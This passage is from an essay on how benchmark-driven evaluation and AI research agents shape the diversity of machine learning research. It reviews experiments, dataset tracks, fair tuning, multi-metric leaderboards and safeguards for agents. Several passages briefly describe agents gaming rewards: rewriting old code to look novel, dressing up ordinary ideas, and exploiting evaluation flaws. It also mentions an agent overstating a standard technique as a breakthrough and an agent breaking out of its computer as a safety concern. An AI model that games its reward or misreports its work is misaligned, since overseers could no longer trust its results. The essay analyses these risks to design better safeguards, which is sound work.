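Even if AI agents wrote many similar papers, that alone wouldn't end work on any existing approach. Suppose researchers submit 1,000 papers a year to a conference, five on each of 200 approaches, and agents add 4,000 papers on just 20 of these approaches. The papers become more alike on average, but people are still working on all 200 approaches.

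Limited space at the conference could turn this into an absolute loss. If the conference still accepts 1,000 papers and picks them at random from the 5,000, each paper has a 20% chance of acceptance. An approach with five papers has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of having none accepted. Of the 180 approaches that agents ignored, about 59 would be missing from the program, although nobody had stopped working on them. Real reviewers don't choose at random and might favor unusual papers. They might also prefer papers with a clear score, which are quicker to judge when there are many submissions.

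The figures from OpenAI and Anthropic show that agents do a great deal of work at those two companies, but they don't show what share of published AI research comes from agents or whether agents' papers crowd out other work.

### Reasons to expect broader research

AI agents could also weaken some of the pressures that narrowed research before, because an agent has no career to protect when it spends a week on an idea that fails. This helps only if the people who choose its question and pay for its computing, who do have careers to protect, are willing to accept such failures.

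Researchers may be more willing to test unusual ideas when failure is cheap. Suppose an unusual idea has a 2% chance of working and takes a person a month to test. Someone who tests 100 such ideas has an 87% chance of at least one success but needs more than eight years. If AI agents spend 20 hours on each idea at $22 an hour, they can test all 100 for $44,000. A research group might spend that much on ideas that no doctoral student could risk. But the chance of a success is lower if the ideas all come from one model, because they may share a mistaken assumption.

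People can also tell agents to search widely. Wen and colleagues started nine agents on different research directions and let another nine choose their own. They sorted the agents' ideas into 11 families of methods and measured variety by the Shannon entropy, H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, where pₖ is the share of agents working on family k. H is 3.17 bits when nine agents work on nine different families, and 0.50 bits when eight of the nine work on the same one. The agents without assigned directions soon concentrated on a few families, such as training a model on its own answers. Those with assigned directions stayed more varied, improved faster and reached a higher final score.

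In the August experiment, however, Chen and colleagues gave five agents five different ideas from human researchers and saw no improvement. Across the ten behaviors, the variety of the agents' ideas stayed roughly flat or declined slightly while their scores kept rising. If variety doesn't reliably raise the score, a team that cares only about the score has no reason to pursue it. Someone who wants variety for the sake of the field would have to ask for it separately.

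Asking agents for novel methods can work. In two more runs, Chen and colleagues accepted a method only if a language model judged it sufficiently novel. The winning method's novelty rating rose from 39 to 64 in one run and from 42 to 66 in the other, while the human ideas rated 36 and 41. People would need to check these ratings, since they come from a single model and Zhong and colleagues found another agent describing a standard technique as a breakthrough.

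Telling every agent to be original may not make their ideas more varied as a group. All five of the agent designs that Tang and Yang tested encouraged novelty, and the instructions for one of them, Agent Laboratory, called for ideas "unlike anything seen before". Its ideas moved farthest from the starting papers, to a distance of 0.382, close to the 0.410 of later human work. But they also had the lowest breadth of the five designs, at 0.541. Agents given the same instruction to be original may all move away from existing work in the same direction. Assigning each agent a different direction, as Wen and colleagues did, would probably work better.

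The most hopeful argument is that agents will free people to work on questions that have no score. Wen and colleagues point out that working on well-specified problems leaves researchers less time for the vaguer, riskier projects that most need human judgment. The August experiment offers some support, because agents that began with a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own. If people add so little to work that can be scored, they would be more useful on work that can't.

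None of this shows that people will spend the time agents free up on vaguer projects. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck to become designing evaluations that agents can improve on without exploiting flaws. Researchers who move into that work will make more questions scorable. OpenAI describes one case in which agents freed people's time. Several teams held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments, and attendance fell as agents took over the troubleshooting. One team ended the sessions and used the time for other improvements to its systems.

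## Ways to keep shared tests without narrowing research

Most critics of benchmark chasing want to keep benchmarks but change what researchers get credit for. Their proposals address different problems. Using a wider range of datasets doesn't make comparisons fairer, and researchers can still abandon a promising method because it lost a fair comparison.

### New datasets, and getting people to use them

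Machine learning conferences long gave most of their credit to new algorithms, so researchers had little to gain from spending years collecting data. In 2021 NeurIPS started a separate Datasets and Benchmarks track for that work. According to NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025), submissions to the track grew from 987 in 2023 to 1,995 in 2025. The track accepted 25.3% of papers in 2024, almost the same rate as the main program.

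NeurIPS reports that 84% of the papers the track accepted in 2025 introduced a new dataset. *Croissant Baker* (2026), a paper about generating descriptions of datasets, sorts the 497 accepted papers by subject, counting 165 on language, 69 on computer vision, and 84 on health, physics or the life sciences. Without similar counts from before 2021, we can't tell from these figures whether the track broadened the field.

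Koch and colleagues welcomed the track but warned that rewarding people for creating datasets may not diversify which ones researchers use, because communities already made many datasets that got little use. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) surveyed 204 papers that analyze data about students and found little use of three datasets that had won a dataset prize. One appeared in a single paper, and the other two appeared in six each. In research on recommender systems, *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) still finds that a few datasets dominate and many others are rarely used. There seems to be no published study of whether the NeurIPS track made dataset use more even.

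*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, found that 38.2% of them reused material from earlier benchmarks or from exams written for people. The paper recommends using new data because reused material restricts the choice of task and metric and may already be in a model's training data.

Taking part in the track takes a lot of work. Authors must host their data where it will stay available and describe it in a machine-readable format, and 16% of those who answered a survey had trouble with hosting. The 2025 round needed 2,680 reviewers. Of the 155 reviewers who answered the survey, 11% had judged datasets from the paper alone. The chairs also found it hard to compare a dataset that fills a gap in a small research area with one for a popular problem, so they asked senior reviewers to rank the papers and explain the merits of any that scored below average.

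Researchers may also stick to famous datasets because they don't know the alternatives. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) proposes that websites that store datasets describe each dataset by its task and structure. Someone with a new method for sensor readings with missing values could then search for suitable data instead of reusing the datasets from the last paper on the subject.

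Repositories would also have to check the datasets they offer. In one popular dataset on liver disorders, the task was to use blood tests to predict how much people drank. The last column only marked which rows were for training or testing, but the documentation didn't make this clear, and many highly cited papers report models trained to predict that column. In a dataset from a German bank, the documentation mixed up the values of eight variables. Such mistakes lasted for years in famous datasets, so researchers can't assume that obscure ones have fewer.

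Checking data from every subject takes many experts. Longjohn and colleagues suggest volunteer curators, like the editors of a journal, but say it is unclear which incentives would work. They don't test whether better search spreads research over more datasets. A repository can also concentrate research on a few datasets, as Carbonell complained of the Irvine archive in 1992. Longjohn and colleagues want repositories to publish download counts so that creators get credit, but users who sort by downloads would all find the same few datasets.

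Koch and colleagues also call for substantial funding so that people at less wealthy institutions can create datasets. This would give more groups a say in what the field measures, but it is expensive, and researchers might still ignore the new datasets. Funders could therefore pay other teams to test their methods on the new datasets. Reviewers could ask for results on one little-used dataset in addition to the standard ones, which would still allow comparison between papers.

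### Fairer comparisons and other reasons to publish

Many false gains came from researchers who tuned their own method carefully and copied old scores for competing methods. The remedy is an equal tuning budget, which gives every method in the comparison the same number of attempts to find good settings. Comparing six methods with 50 attempts each takes 300 training runs instead of 50, which is hard on small groups unless they can share the results for older methods.

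Equal tuning budgets can mean the same number of attempts or the same computing time. A slow method uses more computing time than a fast one under the first rule and gets fewer attempts under the second. A new method may need more of both, because nobody knows yet which settings suit it. Authors can avoid relying on a single budget by reporting the best validation score each method had reached after 10, 20 and 50 attempts.

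Tuning old and new methods equally can bring neglected methods back, but only if researchers include them in the comparison. The contrastive loss of 2006 and the LSTM of 1997 both looked competitive again once someone tuned them properly.

Longjohn and colleagues also want leaderboards to require a measure of uncertainty with every score. They cite a review of the leaderboard for the search benchmark MS MARCO that found no significant difference among the top three models. If a leaderboard reported such results as ties, a tiny gain would no longer earn first place alone, and an unusual method slightly behind the leader could share the top rank.

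Ties don't always sort models into separate groups. Suppose three models score 90.6, 90.3 and 90.0, and any gap below 0.5 could be due to chance. The first ties with the second and the second with the third, but the first beats the third. Researchers can estimate the uncertainty from the choice of test items without retraining. To measure how much a score varies between training runs, they must train the model several times, which few can afford for the largest models.

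Reviewers could also stop requiring papers to beat the best previous result. For 2026, NeurIPS renamed one of its tracks Evaluations & Datasets and invited negative results and studies of how benchmarks fail. It wrote in the call for papers that submissions "need not introduce a new model or outperform prior work". Decisions were scheduled for September 24, 2026, so it is too early to see any effect on research. The rule covers papers about evaluation, so someone with an unconventional training method that trails the leader still has to convince the main track's reviewers.

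Lotfi and colleagues would extend the idea to new methods by having conferences rank papers in several ways. Suppose reviewers rate one paper 9 for novelty and 3 for performance, and another 7 for both. If the conference averages the ratings, the first paper gets 6 and loses. If it accepts the top papers from each list, the first can be accepted for its novelty alone. Lotfi and colleagues also suggest choosing partly at random among papers of nearly equal merit, as some research funders do with grants. A lottery doesn't share the bias of reviewers who are short of time. These reviewers tend to rely on the benchmark score because it is easy to check, so their errors all favor the same kind of paper.

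This would let in some bad work. Lotfi and colleagues admit that they can't tell good ideas that have been neglected from ideas that deserve to be. They respond that a protected paper should still excel at something, such as rigor or clarity, and that protection should be temporary. They don't test whether such a conference would publish more varied research.

### What concentrated evaluation could lose

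Lotfi and colleagues base their case on exaptation, a term from biology for a trait that evolved for one function and later became important for another. Bones that once worked the jaw, for example, became part of the mammalian middle ear. Ideas can take on new uses in the same way. Researchers designed the U-Net, a neural network, in 2015 to outline structures in biomedical images, and others later made it the core of programs that generate pictures. The attention mechanism came out of work on translation, became the basis of the transformer, and then helped AlphaFold2 predict protein structures.

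People can find a second use for an idea only if somebody has preserved it until then. When a field selects nearly all its work by one rule, it loses some of these ideas, a loss that Lotfi and colleagues call an "exaptation tax".

The attention mechanism emerged in machine translation, even though researchers there had their own benchmark culture. The important factor may have been that several communities worked on different problems with different tests. If so, a field could keep its benchmarks without narrowing its research, as long as no single benchmark determined what everybody worked on.

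Lotfi and colleagues think the loss matters more now because researchers increasingly want systems to be safe, interpretable and aligned with human values as well as capable. Whether a system is fair, unlike whether a photo contains a bird, depends on what people mean by the question, and under reasonable assumptions some definitions of fairness can't all hold at once. If researchers adopt the first convenient measure of such a quality, they may raise their scores for years without getting closer to what they wanted.

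Safety arguably needs more measurement, since it is easy to claim progress toward a vague goal. Lotfi and colleagues agree that researchers should develop such measures, and object only to using them to select research before anyone has checked that they track the goal. Their distinction is useful but too sharp, because some safety questions have answers as definite as the bird's, such as whether an agent broke out of the computer it was supposed to stay on.

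They also argue that their proposals are worthwhile insurance, because the field would risk only some efficiency to protect ideas it may badly need. That holds when the protected share of research is small, but a larger share would displace more useful work.

### Counting size, speed and energy

A method can also look like a failure because the leaderboard measures only what the method does badly. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020) analyze this in *Utility is in the Eye of the User* with the economic concept of utility, the benefit someone gets from a product. In their model, a system's value on a leaderboard depends only on its rank, while its value to users depends on accuracy, size, speed, energy use, fairness and robustness, which different users weigh differently.

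The two kinds of value can rank models in opposite orders. Take two invented models and two users who subtract points for slow answers:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92% | 90% |
| Time per answer | 400 milliseconds | 50 milliseconds |
| Leaderboard rank | 1 | 2 |
| Value if each 100 milliseconds costs 1 point | 88.0 | 89.5 |
| Value if each 100 milliseconds costs 0.1 point | 91.6 | 89.95 |

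Model A is 2 points more accurate than model B but 350 milliseconds slower. B is the better choice for users who would give up more than about 0.57 point of accuracy to save 100 milliseconds, as someone running a live translation app might. Someone processing documents overnight should choose A.

A model's leaderboard rank also improves only when it overtakes another model, while users benefit from any improvement. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky imagine a task on which a simple word-counting model scores 78%, an LSTM 81% and a large transformer 92%. Many people would welcome a lightweight model that scored 85%, but it would only come second on a leaderboard, so researchers have little reason to build it.

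Ethayarajh and Jurafsky want leaderboards to require figures for each model's size, energy use, training time and speed. Users could choose how much each measure counts and get their own ranking, or filter out models too large for their machines. A group that can't afford to train the most accurate model could still compete on efficiency. Leaderboard organizers could also estimate what a typical user wants by asking, for instance, how much people would pay to cut a model's delay from 200 to 100 milliseconds.

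Publishing figures such as model size may not be enough to change what people build. The leaderboard for SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, lists the size of each model but ignores it in the ranking, and most submissions were still large models. People also built efficient models without a leaderboard rewarding them, because lower costs are useful in themselves. DistilBERT, for example, is 40% smaller and 60% faster than the language model BERT and keeps 97% of its performance.

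DistilBERT is a compressed copy of BERT, so a leaderboard that rewards small models could fill up with smaller versions of the same design. Scoring models on energy use might encourage more variety, since it would give credit to spiking neural networks, which work quite differently. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue from examples and don't measure whether extra metrics lead researchers to different methods.

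### Applications and longer funding

Researchers could also keep methods varied by starting from problems outside machine learning, since different problems need different methods. Rolnick, Aspuru-Guzik and colleagues (2024), in *Application-Driven Innovation in Machine Learning*, contrast this approach with designing general methods for standard benchmarks. Mapping land from satellite images and identifying animals in photographs both count as image classification. But a mapping program must be efficient enough to run over huge areas, while ecologists need to know how certain each identification is so they can use it in their statistics.

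These demands can favor methods that rank low on general leaderboards. In many satellite problems, a random forest, which combines many simple decision trees, works better than transformers designed for images. Methods developed for one application can also be useful in others. Researchers developed Fourier neural operators to solve equations for fluid flow, and others have used them to increase the resolution of climate data and predict the properties of materials.

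Rolnick and colleagues say reviewers discourage work on specific applications by asking for ImageNet results even when ImageNet has little to do with the problem, dismissing whole fields such as agriculture as niche, and rejecting methods as too simple because they work without complicated parts. They want at least some reviewers of each paper to know the application, and they ask hiring committees to expect fewer papers, because collecting data and getting to know its users takes time.

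Some researchers believe application-driven research could diversify the field's directions, but they don't test this. Such research could also make results harder to compare, as they are in research on satellite images, so each application would need a few shared tests of its own.

Longer grants would give new methods time to catch up. Lotfi and colleagues propose such grants, with a time limit and a review of the results afterward. They cite an analysis of 65 million papers and patents in which small teams more often changed the direction of research, while large teams more often developed existing ideas. This suggests giving many small grants instead of a few large ones, although small teams may simply choose different problems.

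Long-term funding wastes some money on failures that nobody notices for years, as DARPA's early grants did. It may also be unnecessary if rich companies already pay for enough long-term research. Lotfi and colleagues reply that these companies would then choose which questions get explored, and may neglect those whose answers benefit everybody but earn the companies nothing.

### Safeguards for research agents

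Changing what people get credit for takes years of argument among reviewers, universities and funders. A developer can change what an agent gets credit for in an afternoon, so safeguards for agents are much easier to try. The simplest is to reward variety as well as the score:

reward = score + λ × novelty

Novelty could be the distance between an agent's program and the most similar earlier ones, as in Lehman and Stanley's mazes, and λ sets how much it counts. Suppose the original program gets 80% accuracy, novelty runs from 0 to 1, and λ is 10 points:

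| Change | Accuracy | Novelty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust one setting | 80.3 | 0.05 | 80.8 |
| Switch to a new network, not yet tuned | 78.0 | 0.50 | 83.0 |
| Rewrite the old code to look different | 80.0 | 0.60 | 86.0 |

With the novelty reward, an agent keeps the new network, which it would discard if it followed accuracy alone. But the highest reward goes to a program that does exactly what the old one did. Novelty has become a target, so by Goodhart's law the novelty score stops measuring what the developer wanted. If a language model judges novelty from a description, agents can earn the reward by describing ordinary ideas in unusual terms.

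Quality-diversity algorithms, which Lotfi and colleagues mention in passing, avoid part of this problem. They sort solutions into kinds and keep the best of each, so a strange program has to beat only others of its kind to survive. In the example, the untuned network would stay as the best of its kind, while the rewritten code would have to compete with the original. This works only if the algorithm sorts programs by what they do rather than how their code looks. Whoever defines the kinds also decides which variety counts, and agents may get a familiar method to pass as a new kind, so people would have to inspect samples.

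A second safeguard is to run agents on several different language models. Tang and Yang's results suggest that this helps only a little, because different models proposed similar ideas. It also lowers performance if some of the models are weaker. Giving each agent its own direction or reading list may help more, though Anthropic's experiments with assigned directions had mixed results. Developers can also interrupt an agent that has settled on one approach, as the fork-and-flush method does.

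A hidden test, which the agent can't access and the developer uses only once, guards against false gains. Longjohn and colleagues also describe living datasets, to which the creators keep adding new examples, but these additions make scores from different years hard to compare. If model A scored 80 last year and model B scores 78 on this year's version, someone has to run A again to find out which is better, and that may be impossible if its owner has withdrawn it. Hidden tests also do little to keep research varied, because a hundred agents can all settle on one method and pass without cheating.

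The last safeguard is to reserve part of the computing budget for questions that have no score. A laboratory with 1,000 agent-days a week could set aside 200 for work such as explaining why a method fails. This keeps unscored work going however easy scored results become to produce, but people have to judge the answers. If the 200 agent-days produce 40 reports, and each takes an expert a day to assess, the laboratory needs eight experts working full time. Agents did poorly on the two open questions that Kirgis and colleagues set them, so much of the early output might be useless.

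When a deadline approaches, managers can also easily move the reserved computing to work with visible results, or relabel a benchmark project as open research. It would help if the laboratory published how it used the reserve and let people outside the product teams choose the questions.

### Whether more metrics spoil the comparison

Many of these proposals add ways to succeed, which could stop benchmarks from settling disputes, the very thing that made them useful. DARPA's speech contests settled an old dispute because everyone had agreed on one score. With several scores, each side could point to the one it won, as already happens in machine unlearning.

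A little probability shows how quickly clear winners disappear. Call a model unbeaten if no other model is better on every metric. Suppose ten models have unrelated scores on two metrics, and sort them from best to worst on the first. The model in place k is unbeaten only if it has the best second score among the top k, and the chance of that is 1/k. The expected number of unbeaten models is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10, or about 2.9. More metrics make it worse:

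| Unrelated metrics | Unbeaten models out of ten, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 8.1 |

With five metrics, most of the models could be called the best in some sense. But real metrics are usually related. There are fewer unbeaten models when scores rise together, as they do on similar tasks, and more when metrics conflict, as accuracy and low cost usually do.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky would answer that no single ranking can suit users who want different things. If one user needs speed and another needs accuracy, a single number hides this difference without resolving it. This is a good reply for people choosing a model to use. It helps researchers less when they want to know which of two ideas is better, because they need a comparison that neither side can adjust afterward.

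Benchmark organizers can account for qualities besides accuracy, such as model size, by turning them into limits. EfficientQA, a question-answering contest, restricted the resources that entrants could use. A benchmark could have one ranking for models that fit on a phone, another for models that need a single graphics chip, and a third without limits. Each would have one metric and a clear winner, and a method that does badly in the third could still lead the first. The organizers would have to attract enough entrants to each ranking and set the limits before anyone knew which methods those limits would favor.
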